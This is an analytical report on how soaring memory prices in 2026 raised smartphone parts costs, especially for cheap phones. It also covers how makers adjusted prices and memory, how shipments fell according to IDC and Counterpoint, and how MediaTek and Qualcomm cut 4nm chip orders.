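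The second check uses Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026), published in July. It estimates that the parts cost of a low-end phone in a similar configuration rose 70% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and that almost all of the increase was memory. If the parts again cost $100 at the start, they cost $170 a year later. If memory was 54% of that, it cost about $92 and everything else $78. Assuming the other parts also cost $78 a year earlier, memory cost the remaining $22, or about 22% of the total. Its price therefore rose 4.2-fold, from $22 to $92.

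A starting share of 22% is close to the 20% that Counterpoint gives for the following quarter. The fourfold price rise agrees with a statement by Lu Weibing, president of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, a large memory buyer. Lu, quoted by Saleem, said the same memory configuration had become nearly four times as expensive since the first quarter of 2025. He put the increase at about 1,500 yuan, a little over $200, for 12 GB of DRAM and 512 GB of storage. Xiaomi had a reason to stress its costs, since it was raising prices on its budget brand, Redmi. But IDC also estimated a rise of nearly 300%, or nearly fourfold, and Saleem reported in *Memory Costs Now Make Up Nearly Half Of A Given Smartphone’s BOM* that TrendForce had a typical set of 8 GB and 256 GB up nearly 200%, or nearly threefold, by the first quarter.

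Counterpoint's July study fits these figures less well. It puts the second-quarter rise in smartphone memory prices at more than 80%. If memory was already 43% of a phone's parts cost, an 80% rise would bring its share to about 58%, while a 54% share requires a rise of only about 56%. Prices may have risen faster than Counterpoint forecast in March, making the 54% too low by the end of the quarter. But a 58% share would be harder to square with the 70% yearly increase, because memory's share would have had to be nearly 29% in the second quarter of 2025.

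An earlier estimate is harder to reconcile with the 70%. In December 2025, Counterpoint estimated that parts costs for phones under $200 had risen 20–30% since the start of that year, according to Reuters' *Rising chip costs to push global smartphone shipments down in 2026* (2025). Compounding that with the 25% increase in the first quarter and the 24% or more implied for the second gives a total increase of at least 85%. The two totals start from different quarters and may cover different phones, but the difference is large. The 54% is a reasonable estimate for a cheap phone in the second quarter of 2026, but it could be off by several points and is more likely too low than too high.

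### Why cheap phones suffer most

A gigabyte of memory costs much the same in a $150 phone as in a $1,000 phone, while the screen, cameras and processor cost less in the cheaper one. When memory prices rise, the cheaper phone's total parts cost therefore rises by a larger percentage, even though the expensive phone usually has more memory and its cost rises by more dollars.

The LPDDR5 contract price Saleem gives, about $10 per gigabyte, lets us convert Counterpoint's second-quarter shares into rough dollar amounts. If that price applies to every phone, 6 GB of DRAM costs $60. If that is 35% of the parts cost, the parts cost about $171 in total. The same calculation works for Counterpoint's mid-range and premium phones, using its March forecasts of their DRAM and NAND shares.

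| | Entry-level | Mid-range | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM and storage | 6 GB + 128 GB | 8 GB + 256 GB | 16 GB + 512 GB |
| DRAM at $10 per GB | $60 | $80 | $160 |
| NAND | $33 | $64 | $125 |
| All other parts | $79 | $256 | $410 |
| Total parts cost | $171 | $400 | $696 |
| Memory's share | 54% | 36% | 41% |

These are illustrations, not teardown results, but the amounts are plausible for phones in these price classes. The single DRAM price is a simplification, since the cheap phone uses LPDDR4X and the other two use LPDDR5X. NAND costs about 25 cents per gigabyte in all three, so Counterpoint's model does seem to use about the same memory prices for cheap and expensive phones. At these prices, Lu's set of 12 GB of DRAM and 512 GB of NAND would cost about $250. If the 1,500 yuan is the increase in what Xiaomi paid, a nearly fourfold rise puts the new price of the set at roughly 2,000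 yuan, or a little under $300, which is close to that estimate.

The premium phone's memory costs about three times as much as the entry-level phone's, and its other parts cost about five times as much. If all memory prices rose another 10%, the entry-level maker would pay $9 more per phone, which is 12% of what it spends on other parts. The premium maker would pay $28 or $29 more, but that is only 7% of what it spends on other parts. It also has more expensive parts to economize on. Omdia estimates that using a previous-generation processor can cut the processor's cost by 30–40%, while makers of low-end phones had already made most of the cuts they could.

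Cheap phones also use the type of memory whose supply is shrinking fastest. *'저가폰의 비애'… 제조사들, 부품값 급등에 "남는 게 없다" 손절* (장, 2026) reports that Counterpoint expected the supply of LPDDR4 to shrink by more than 40% in 2026, making it uneconomic to supply for entry-level phones. LPDDR4 has become about as scarce as newer memory, so phone makers can't easily fall back on it the way makers of cheap products fall back on older, unwanted parts in most shortages. Many cheap processors also don't work with anything newer.

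Finally, parts make up a larger share of the selling price of a cheap phone than of an expensive one, according to Counterpoint research cited in *메모리값 상승에 저가폰 '직격탄'…2030년 출하량 40%↓* (권, 2026). The maker therefore has little profit to give up before it loses money on each phone. Even so, if the entry-level phone in the table sold for $250, its $93 of memory would be only about 37% of the retail price.

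### DRAM overtakes the processor in premium phones

TrendForce put memory's usual share of a phone's cost at 10–15% and estimated that it had grown to 30–40% by early 2026. Wccftech rounded this up to "nearly half" in its headline. In 2025, memory was already over 10% of the parts cost of Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max, according to Counterpoint figures in MacTech (2026).

For mid-range phones, with wholesale prices of $400 to $600, Counterpoint estimated that memory made up 25% of parts cost in the first quarter of 2026 (14% DRAM and 11% NAND). It expected 36% in the second quarter. In July it raised that estimate to 40%, with total parts cost up 52% from a year earlier, another sign that memory prices rose faster in the spring than it had forecast. If memory cost four times as much as a year before and ended at 40% of the total, it accounts for about 46 of the 52 percentage points, and other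 parts account for the rest.

In Counterpoint's March forecast, memory makes up a larger share of the cost of premium phones (wholesale prices above $800) than of mid-range ones, with DRAM at 23% and NAND at 18% in the second quarter. Omdia, by contrast, found that memory's share falls quickly as phones get more expensive. The results differ because Counterpoint's premium example has 16 GB of DRAM and 512 GB of NAND, twice the memory of its mid-range example, while its other parts cost only about 60% more. Many expensive phones have less memory than that.

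By July, Counterpoint estimated that DRAM had passed the processor as the most expensive component of a premium phone, and that total parts cost had risen nearly 50% in a year. A year earlier, the most expensive component had usually been the processor, which came from Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite series or MediaTek's flagship Dimensity series, each company's most expensive phone chips.

Omdia, also writing in July, still called the processor the largest cost in phones above $600. Its data were from the first quarter, before the spring price rises, and covered a much wider range of phones than Counterpoint, whose example has 16 GB of DRAM. With 12 GB, the DRAM would cost a quarter less, and the processor might still be the largest cost. TrendForce's *Smartphone Market Bulletin* (2026) of 7 August also calls memory the largest cost component, but it may be counting DRAM and NAND together,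 which would make memory more likely to rank first.

The order could change again because flagship processors are moving to the more expensive 2nm process, which Counterpoint expects to raise the cost of coming premium phones further. For now, large amounts of storage add the most. Counterpoint estimated that the parts for a 1 TB iPhone 18 Pro Max would cost nearly $300 more than those for the equivalent iPhone 17 Pro Max. TrendForce's *Memory Costs Drive Up iPhone 18 Series BOM* (2026) also attributes the new iPhones' higher parts cost to memory.

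### The share at the end of 2026

In November 2026, news reports again gave the figure of 54%, this time attributing it to Counterpoint. 황 reported that memory's share of a low-end phone's parts cost had risen from 20% to 54% in a year, and Moon cited the same two figures from Jan Stryjak, a Counterpoint analyst. Since Moon credits the March estimates in a caption, the November figure may be the old forecast for the second quarter rather than a new calculation.

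The 54% estimate would still be roughly right. In August, Choi (2026), writing for Counterpoint, expected phone DRAM prices to rise only about 10% in the third quarter, and 황 reported that they were flat in the fourth. If DRAM was 35% of the parts cost in the second quarter and its price then rose 10%, with everything else unchanged, memory's total share would now be just under 56%. If NAND prices also rose 20%, it would be about 57%. Omdia's and IDC's higher estimates would have risen by a similar amount or less.

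Hwang's headline is correct that memory's share of the cost grew 2.7-fold in a year, from 20% to 54%. But if the other parts cost the same, memory's price has to rise 4.7-fold to produce that change.

The difference matters for 2027 because Counterpoint expects phone DRAM prices to jump again in the first quarter, and IDC (2026) expects memory prices to keep rising until at least 2028. When memory was 20% of a cheap phone's parts cost, a 10% rise in memory prices added 2% to the total. At 54%, the same rise adds 5.4% but increases memory's share by only about two points, to 56%. The share could therefore stay fairly steady in 2027 while cheap phones still get much more expensive to make.

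## What happened to phone prices and sales

In 2026, phone makers responded to more expensive parts by raising prices, accepting less profit, fitting less memory, using older processors and discontinuing phones. Many did several of these at once.

### How phone makers responded

Prices rose first in poorer countries, and by April they were up by as much as 40–50% in several emerging markets, according to *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026 as Global Smartphone Shipments Decline* (Popal, Scarsella and colleagues, 2026). Makers of expensive phones mostly waited until their summer launches to raise prices. Apple, Google and Samsung then added roughly $100 to their premium models, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData cited in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* (Gibson, 2026). Google's Pixel 11 was among the phones that went up. On a $1,200 phone, $100 is an increase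 of about 8%.

Even a modest price increase can lose a phone maker many sales, because people often shop within a price band. In the second quarter, vivo's increases pushed several of its key models out of the bands where they had to compete, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q2 2026 Global Smartphone Shipments Slump to Lowest Q2 Level* (2026).

Apple was the only major maker that didn't raise phone prices that quarter. Samsung had launched its Galaxy S26 Ultra earlier in the year at about the same price as the previous model. Memory was getting much more expensive, so both companies probably earned less on each phone than they would have a year earlier, except on phones built with memory bought at old prices. Both had raised prices by the autumn.

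Google also reduced the starting memory of its Pro phones, from 16 GB of DRAM in the previous models to 12 GB in the Pixel 11 Pro models. At the contract price of about $10 per gigabyte, this saves Google about $40 a phone, yet the new phones cost buyers more than the previous ones. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) describes a similar trend across the market, with expensive phones settling at 12 GB, mid-range phones going back to 8 GB and entry-level phones staying at around 4 GB.

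Counterpoint Research's *Smartphone OEMs Migrating to Older, Budget SoCs* (2026) reported in April that makers of budget and mid-range phones were switching to older processors, but named no models. IDC found that Chinese makers were repackaging older phones and reverting to 4G versions to keep prices under $200. Using 4G saves money on the processor, but most 4G processors need LPDDR4 memory, which is also scarce.

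Xiaomi is the clearest case of a maker giving up sales. In the first quarter it shipped fewer older models to avoid raising their prices sharply, and in the second it kept cutting back on cheap phones to protect its profits. Across the industry, shipments of phones under $100 fell almost 60% in the second quarter (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). That drop includes phones that still sell but now cost more than $100, such as one whose price rose from $95 to $110.

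### Shipments through the third quarter

Research firms count shipments, the phones that makers send to shops and carriers. Shipments can exceed sales when shops are stocking up. In the last quarter of 2025, shipments still grew 2.3%, partly because people bought phones before expected price increases, according to IDC (2026). Shipments then fell faster each quarter.

| Quarter | Phones shipped (IDC) | Change on the year (IDC) | Change on the year (Counterpoint) |
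|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 289.7 million | down 4.1% | down 3.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 276.3 million | down 7.4% | down 11% |
| Q3 2026 | 255.3 million | down 22.0% | down 20% |

*2026 Smartphone Shipments to Post Worst Annual Decline on Record* (ictbusiness.biz) provides Counterpoint's first-quarter figure, and *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline* (Singh, 2026) provides its third-quarter figure.

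Counterpoint's estimate of an 11% fall in the second quarter is the highest of the three available. IDC first estimated 6.7% and revised this to 7.4% in *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026). Omdia estimated 6%, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments shrink 20% in Q3/2026 as memory crisis reshapes competition*.

Part of the gap comes from the firms' estimates for Apple. Counterpoint and IDC both gave Apple about 20% of the market that quarter, but Counterpoint estimated that Apple's shipments rose 3% from a year earlier, while IDC estimated 14.9%. The firms probably disagree about how many iPhones Apple shipped in the spring of 2025.

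IDC and Omdia largely agree about the third quarter. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) called the 22% fall in shipments the largest on record for any quarter, and Omdia's count of 254.7 million phones is within a million of IDC's.

IDC's figures for each maker, with the third quarter from Gibson (2026), in *Smartphone shipments tank, with worse to come*, show how unevenly the fall was spread:

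| Maker | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | up 3.6% | up 8.1% | down 5.8% |
| Apple | up 3.3% | up 14.9% | down 4.0% |
| Xiaomi | down 19.1% | down 26.4% | down 29.2% |
| OPPO | down 9.9% | down 17.1% | down 34.5% |
| vivo | down 6.8% | down 19.6% | down 31.5% |
| All others | down 4.2% | down 13.1% | down 32.5% |

In the second quarter, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo together shipped 22.3 million fewer phones than a year earlier. The whole market shrank by 22.0 million, so the gains and losses of all other makers almost canceled out.

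Apple and Samsung had earlier grown while the Chinese brands fell, but by the third quarter they were shrinking too. They accounted for only 6 million of the 72 million phones the market lost, or about 8%, and their combined share rose to 45% from 37% a year earlier. The makers outside the top five, which had come through the first quarter fairly well, were now falling as fast as OPPO and vivo.

Some of Apple's fall may have little to do with memory. By late 2025, Apple had decided to move its next basic iPhone from autumn 2026 to early 2027. IDC expected this to cut iPhone shipments by 4.2% in 2026 (Popal, Reith and Scarsella, 2025, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025*).

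### Supply contracts and product mix

Apple and Samsung had an advantage because they sold more expensive phones and had secured memory early. IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) noted that their cash and long-term agreements let them secure it 12 to 24 months ahead. Samsung also makes memory itself.

Selling expensive phones helps a maker because memory is usually a smaller part of their cost and their buyers can more easily pay extra. In rich countries, many of those buyers also pay in interest-free installments. Chinese makers have tried to move toward higher prices, but IDC found that more people choose a premium brand when the price gap narrows. A Xiaomi phone, for example, loses its main attraction if it is only slightly cheaper than a Samsung.

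Apple has both advantages, so their effects are hard to separate. Samsung is a better test because it also sells many cheap phones. Counterpoint found that Samsung held up relatively well in India and the Middle East in the second quarter, helped by better availability, fewer price increases and summer promotions. In the third quarter, its entry-level and mid-range Galaxy A phones helped it stay competitive, according to Omdia figures in Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. Samsung's cheap phones did better than its rivals' cheap phones, which suggests that its advantage came from supply rather than product mix.

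IDC estimates that Huawei's shipments rose 19.9% in the second quarter, after it held prices steady in China while its Android competitors raised theirs. Counterpoint put the growth at 6%, but both firms agree that Huawei's shipments grew while those of the other large Chinese brands fell.

In May, TrendForce warned that phone makers might struggle to buy all the memory they had contracted for at the end of 2025, because they were going to make fewer phones. By late November, Samsung was cutting phone production after unsold expensive models piled up, according to TrendForce's analysis in *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan, 2026). Samsung had therefore shipped more phones earlier in the year than people were buying.

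### IDC's forecasts for 2026 and 2027

IDC changed its official forecast for 2026 four times in a year.

| Date of forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Average price in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 | down 0.9% | $465 | not given |
| 26 February 2026 | down 12.9% | $523 | up 2% |
| 26 May 2026 | down 13.9% | $550 | down 1.1% |
| 26 August 2026 | down 16.7% | $581 | down about 3% (implied) |
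| 2 December 2026 | down 14.0% | $586 | down 12.6% |

Forecasts changed most between December 2025 and February 2026. On 18 December IDC kept its official forecast but added two more pessimistic scenarios, in which shipments fell 2.9% or 5.2% and average prices rose by at most 8%. Ten weeks later, Popal and Jeronimo (2026), in *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026*, forecast a fall more than twice as large as in the worse scenario. Memory prices had risen much faster that winter than either IDC or TrendForce had expected.

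In May, IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) added the war in Iran as a cause of the decline, because the war had raised oil and transport prices. IDC still considered memory the main cause.

In December, IDC forecast 1.09 billion phones for 2026, about 34 million more than it had forecast in August, and 953 million for 2027, 72 million fewer than in August. The 2027 total would be the first below a billion since 2012. One possible reason for the changes is that some makers brought production forward. IDC noticed in October that several had raised their production plans, despite weak sales, because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027. But even if this accounts for all of the extra phones in 2026, it explains less than half of the cut to 2027.

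Counterpoint's forecasts for 2026 changed much less. In February it predicted that shipments would fall 12.4%, and in June it predicted 13.9%, according to Counterpoint Research's *2026 smartphone shipments to post worst annual decline on record* (2026). Its forecast rose to 14.3% in August (IT之家, *Counterpoint预测2026年全球智能手机出货量下降14.3%，三星、华为逆势增长*, 2026) and returned to 13.9% in November. The two firms' forecasts for 2026 are therefore almost identical.

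The two firms' forecasts for 2027 are far apart. Counterpoint expects a fall of only 6%, according to IANS's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026), though in August it expected a fall of 1.4%. Both firms have changed their forecasts so much in three months that neither figure is very reliable, but both now expect a second year of decline.

In July some phone makers thought demand might suffer less than feared, with shipments down by a single-digit percentage and higher prices raising the total value of sales, according to *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines* (Wang, 2026). This was reasonable at the time, since by IDC's count shipments in the first half of 2026 were only about 6% lower than a year earlier.

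After the third quarter, phone shipments were very unlikely to end 2026 less than 10% down. Makers would have to ship about 320 million phones in the fourth quarter, only 5% fewer than a year earlier, while IDC's December forecast implies about 268 million, a fall of 20%. Early figures from China support the lower number, with sales to consumers down 22% during the November shopping festival, according to 快科技's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026).

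The phone makers were right about the value of sales. IDC's figures imply that this value will grow by about 11% in 2026, even with 14% fewer phones sold.

### Why the average price rises faster than most prices

IDC expects the average phone to cost $586 in 2026 and $682 in 2027, an increase of 16.5% in 2027 and nearly 50% over two years. Most phones will not get 50% more expensive. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that the average also rises when cheap phones disappear.

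Suppose a shop sells four phones at $150 and six at $650, for an average price of $450. The next year it sells only two of the cheap phones and again sells six of the expensive ones, all at their old prices. The average rises almost 17%, to $525, even though no phone's price has changed. The average would have risen by about the same amount if the shop had sold all ten phones and raised every price by 17%. Buyers of the expensive phones would pay 17% more in the second case and no more in the first, but the average doesn't show this difference.

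IDC forecasts that the average phone price will rise from $455 in 2025 to $682 in 2027, both because fewer cheap phones will be sold and because other phones will cost more. It expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million to about 180 million over the same period, or from 42% of the market to 19%. Assuming those cheap phones cost $140 on average, all other phones averaged about $684 in 2025. If these prices didn't change, the loss of cheap phones alone would raise the overall average to about $581, which is a little over half of the forecast increase. For the rest, the average price of the other phones would have to rise by about 18% over the two years.

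This split is rough. A phone whose price rises from $180 to $220 counts here as a cheap phone that disappeared, rather than as a price increase. Some of the 18% will also come from people buying more iPhones, not from higher prices. For someone choosing a new phone, a better guide is IDC's expectation that major brands will raise prices by 10–30%, reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

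Average memory per phone is misleading in the same way. TrendForce expected the average phone to have 8.5 GB of DRAM in 2026, 10% more than in 2025, even though makers were cutting memory in new models. The average rises because phones with 2 or 3 GB are leaving the market.

### Who loses when cheap phones disappear

About 173 million of the phones shipped in 2025 cost less than $100. Their buyers live mostly in poorer countries, where IDC expects shipments to fall the most. In May it forecast that 2026 shipments would drop 23% in the Middle East and Africa and 14% in Asia outside China and Japan, a region that includes India and Southeast Asia. For North America, where 60% of the phones shipped in early 2026 cost more than $800, it forecast a 6.3% drop. These regional forecasts are half a year old, but IDC's global forecast barely changed between May and December.

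Omdia estimated that smartphone shipments in India fell 5% to 30.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, which was not much worse than the rest of the world. Steep falls followed in the summer, and by August IDC expected shipments in emerging markets as a group to drop by more than 20% in 2026.

Higher prices mean that retailers have to tie up more money to keep the same number of phones in stock. Omdia found that this made distributors and retailers cautious about restocking for the holidays. Customers with little money may therefore find fewer models to choose from as well as higher prices.

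IT之家's *Counterpoint：预计2027年全球智能手机出货再降6%* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects some buyers to pay for a better phone, but more to keep their old one longer or buy a refurbished one. The fall in shipments therefore overstates how many people go without a phone, since IDC's figures leave out refurbished ones. First-time buyers are probably worst off, because they have no old phone to keep. Shipment figures don't show how many of them bought a used phone and how many bought nothing.

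IDC considers phones under $100 permanently uneconomical. Memory prices make it plausible that they will remain so for at least several years. At spring 2026 prices, a phone with 4 GB of DRAM and 64 GB of storage contains about $56 of memory, which leaves less than $44 for every other part, assembly, shipping and the shop's margin. If DRAM falls to $8 per gigabyte in 2028, as Jeff Pu expects, the 4 GB will still cost $32, compared with $6 to $10 before the surge. Even in Pu's best case for buyers, $4 per gigabyte, it would cost $16.

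## How MediaTek and Qualcomm cut their chip orders

Phone makers order processors months before a phone goes on sale. The first reports that MediaTek and Qualcomm were cutting production came in early April 2026, when phone shipments were only about 4% lower than a year earlier.

### The reports of early April 2026

On 1 April an X account that summarizes financial news posted that American brokerages had lowered their price targets for MediaTek and two other Taiwanese chip companies. According to the post, which TechNave reprinted, the brokers saw an inventory correction starting in processors for Chinese phones, meaning that phone makers were using up chips they already had before ordering more.

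By the next day, Saleem had put the cut at 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, or 15 to 20 million chips, in Wccftech's *MediaTek, Qualcomm Reportedly Slash Shipments Of 4nm Mobile Chips*, citing only "recent reports". Like the brokers, Saleem stresses weak demand for Chinese phones, so the number may come from their note.

The Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, citing its own sources, reported that MediaTek had begun to reduce its 4nm wafer starts and that its overall wafer input was about 15% lower than a year earlier, according to TrendForce's *MediaTek, Qualcomm Reportedly Cut 4nm Wafer Starts* (2026). The newspaper's 15% figure was for MediaTek alone and covered all its wafers, but TrendForce's headline applies it to both companies' 4nm wafers. TrendForce relied on Wccftech for its report of Qualcomm's cut.

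The trade newspaper DIGITIMES followed around 7 April with Chen's *MediaTek, Qualcomm reportedly cut smartphone AP orders with TSMC*. (An AP, or application processor, is a phone's main chip.) The newspaper's *Weekly news roundup* (Chen, 2026) puts the cut at 10–15% of both companies' wafer starts on TSMC's advanced nodes. A post by the journalist Dan Nystedt, which AI Gossip (2026) republished, specifies 4nm and 3nm. The DIGITIMES coverage is only partial confirmation because its article opens by mentioning earlier reports and the top of its range is the Commercial Times figure, although the newspaper may also have had its own sources.

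The story therefore comes from at most three independent sources: the brokers, Commercial Times and DIGITIMES. All three describe a cut, and the two newspapers roughly agree on its size as a percentage. The wafer count is much less well supported, because every outlet that gives it seems to be repeating Wccftech or the same unnamed source. KOCPC's *Memory costs cannibalize profits* (2026) called it a market rumor. Saleem repeated the same number in May, still without a named source, but applied it to 5nm as well as 4nm.

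### A total or a monthly figure

KOCPC described the 20,000 to 30,000 wafers as a total, and Saleem did not say what period the figure covered. The Vietnamese site Index.vn reported the figure as wafers per month, but its article otherwise follows one of Saleem's almost point by point, so it probably added "per month" by mistake.

If the cut of 15 to 20 million chips is a total, it equals less than 2% of the roughly 1.27 billion phones shipped in 2025. TrendForce forecast at the time that phone production would fall 10% in 2026, or by about 126 million phones, so the cut would equal only 12–16% of that drop. If the figure is monthly, the cut would be 180 to 240 million chips a year. MediaTek and Qualcomm together supplied about 60% of phone processors in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone APSoC Market Share Quarterly*. That is about 750 million chips, so they would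 be cutting 24–32%.

The monthly reading also conflicts with DIGITIMES' percentages. If 15 million chips a month were 15% of the two companies' output on advanced nodes, that output would be 100 million chips a month, or 1.2 billion a year, but they sell only about 750 million a year on all nodes combined. Reading the figure as a total fits better. If 25,000 wafers were 12.5% of the companies' advanced-node production, that production would be 200,000 wafers, or about 140 million chips, which could be half a year's output.

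TSMC publishes its revenue by node but not its capacity, so the cut can't be compared with an official figure for 4nm and 5nm capacity. A large modern plant typically processes tens of thousands of wafers a month. If the reported cut is a total spread over a year, it would free 1,700 to 2,500 wafers a month, a small part of one plant's capacity. If it is a monthly figure, it would free roughly the capacity of a whole plant, which would be a major opening for another customer.

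### From wafers to chips

Saleem's figures imply 750 chips per wafer at the low end (15 million from 20,000 wafers) and about 670 at the high end (20 million from 30,000). If a wafer had no wasted space, the chips would measure about 94 and 106 square millimeters. A common approximation for the number of whole chips on a wafer, which allows for the lost space at the edge, is

N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

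where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one chip. For 750 and 670 chips on a 300 mm wafer, it gives about 86 and 96 square millimeters. If one chip in ten is defective, the chips have to be smaller still, about 78 and 87.

Those sizes are plausible for mid-range processors, though MediaTek and Qualcomm don't publish the actual figures. Flagship processors are larger because they have more powerful computing cores and graphics. If a chip measured 140 square millimeters, a wafer would hold about 450, and the reported cut would come to only 9 to 13.5 million chips before defects. The conversion is therefore right only if most of the canceled wafers were for cheaper processors.

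At 700 chips per wafer, 20,000 to 30,000 wafers yield 14 to 21 million chips, which is close to the published range after rounding. Someone probably calculated one range from the other, so their agreement doesn't confirm the wafer count.

### Why these processors are on 4nm

Saleem names seven MediaTek processors (the Dimensity 7200, 7300, 8200, 8450, 9000, 9300 and 9400) and four from Qualcomm (the Snapdragon 4 Gen 2, 4s Gen 2, 7s Gen 2 and 8 Gen 3). The list covers each company's 4nm products, and Saleem doesn't say how much either company cut any of them. It has at least one mistake, since the Dimensity 9400 is a 3nm chip. TechNave left the 9400 out when it repeated the list.

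A bigger problem is that Samsung probably makes at least some of the three cheaper Snapdragons on Saleem's list, and canceling the ones it makes would free no space at TSMC. Qualcomm has used Samsung's 4nm process for cheaper chips. TechInsights' *Snapdragon 6 Gen 4* (2025) describes Qualcomm moving that mid-range line from Samsung's 4nm to TSMC's, and the three cheaper Snapdragons came out before then.

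A few years ago, flagship phone processors were made on 4nm. MediaTek announced the first phone processor on TSMC's 4nm in 2021, according to SemiAnalysis' *MediaTek Officially Enters The Flagship Mobile Race*. Qualcomm changed its flagship's manufacturing process in a midyear update to save power, Gwennap writes in *Dimensity 9000 now available in Plus Size*. The Dimensity 9300 uses N4P, a later version of 4nm that is 11% faster than the original 5nm process, according to TechInsights' *MediaTek Dimensity 9300 (N4P) Advanced CMOS Process Analysis*.

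Flagship chips have since moved to 3nm, and in the autumn of 2026 to 2nm. Older flagship chips stay on 4nm because moving a finished design to a new node means redoing much of it and paying for new masks, which rarely makes sense for a chip that gets cheaper every year. New mid-range processors use 4nm because it is fast enough and its wafers cost less than 3nm ones. Designers can also save money by selling one design as several products. The Snapdragon 6 Gen 4, for example, probably uses the same die as the more expensive 7s Gen 3, at different clock speeds.

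Expensive memory can also bring some orders to 4nm. If a phone maker saves money by using a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 instead of a new flagship processor, that order moves from 3nm to 4nm. The reported cuts suggest that these orders were too few to offset the ones lost from cheaper phones.

### What the companies' results show

Neither company's results include a wafer count, but both show a sharp fall in phone revenue in the first half of 2026.

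| Quarter | MediaTek, phone chips | Qualcomm, phone chips |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | just under $2.4 billion, down 18% on the quarter | about $6 billion |
| Q2 2026 | about $1.9 billion | $5.09 billion, down 20% on the year |
| Q3 2026 | about $1.9 billion, down 17% on the year | $5.14 billion, down 26% on the year |

The first-quarter figures come from heise's *Qualcomm & Mediatek*. MediaTek's later figures are converted from the Taiwan dollar amounts in TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026). Qualcomm's second-quarter figures come from 박 (2026), in *스마트폰 한파 맞은 AP 양강…미디어텍·퀄컴, AI·車로 돌파구*, and its third-quarter figures come from 金融界's *高通第四财季非GAAP营收超预期，手机芯片收入降26%，下一财季每股收益指引中值低于预期* (2026).

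MediaTek's business fell first, partly because it sells more processors for cheap phones than Qualcomm does. But the 18% drop makes the decline look worse than it was, because sales in the previous quarter had been unusually strong. TechInsights' *Company Earnings* (2026) attributes those sales to a new flagship processor and to customers taking advantage of a favorable exchange rate.

Qualcomm forecast a similar drop for the second quarter, from about $6 billion to $4.9 billion, and the result was slightly better. Its chief financial officer, Akash Palkhiwala, said phone makers "remain cautious on handset builds" because of the memory shortage. Qualcomm expected the Chinese market to hit bottom within months and recover gradually from the third quarter.

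Qualcomm's phone revenue recovered only slightly, rising 1% from the second quarter to the third. The year-on-year figures imply that it rose about 9% between the same quarters of 2025. In November, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said shipments of Chinese Android phones had reached bottom.

MediaTek and Qualcomm cut their orders in April in response to a fall in sales that had already happened. The cuts can't have caused the fall in MediaTek's first-quarter revenue, because the chips it sold that winter came from wafers TSMC had started in 2025. A cut in April would reduce the supply of chips from about the summer, when both companies' phone revenue was nearly unchanged from the previous quarter.

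The fall in revenue also understates the fall in the number of chips they sold. In June MediaTek was preparing to raise prices by 10–20%, according to TrendForce, and EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026) mentions price measures at Qualcomm too. Cheap processors made up a smaller share of sales, which raised the average price further.

MediaTek did not necessarily order fewer wafers when it made fewer phone chips. Revenue from its division for tablets, PCs, cars and modems rose 63% in the year to the third quarter, and some of those products can use the same nodes as phone chips, so MediaTek could have kept part of its 4nm allocation for them. In October it cited "improved capacity availability" as one reason for its growth, according to Liu (2026), in *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%*. Evidently it had been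 short of capacity, though the shortage may have been in 3nm or packaging rather than 4nm.

MediaTek and Qualcomm are now looking to data centers for growth. Liu (2026) reports in *MediaTek, Qualcomm shift focus to cloud AI as smartphones stall* that cloud AI dominated their autumn earnings briefings. MediaTek expects AI accelerators to bring in about $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter, more than its phone chips brought in during the third. Qualcomm's total revenue fell only 3% in its fiscal year to September, according to Telecompaper's *Qualcomm Q4 revenues fall 8% as shift away from smartphones takes time*.

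### Processor shipments in 2026

Shipments of phone processors fell 8% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone SoC Market Q1 2026* (2026). They fell 15% in the first half, according to the firm's *Global Smartphone SoC Shipments Fall 15% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). MediaTek and Qualcomm each shipped over 25% fewer processors in that half.

Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone SoC Model Shipments Tracker Q2 2026* reports a 21% fall in processor shipments for the second quarter alone, and a fall of over 30% for MediaTek and Qualcomm. The summary describes the 21% as a fall in "smartphone shipments", but the figure must refer to processors, because Counterpoint had phone shipments down only 11% that quarter and a 21% fall in processors fits its half-year figure.

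| Supplier | Share in Q1 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaTek | 38% | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Qualcomm | 27% | 22% | 26% | 23% |
| Apple | 15% | 20% | 15% | 19% |
| UNISOC | 10% | 14% | 13% | 13% |
| Samsung | 5% | 7% | 6% | 9% |

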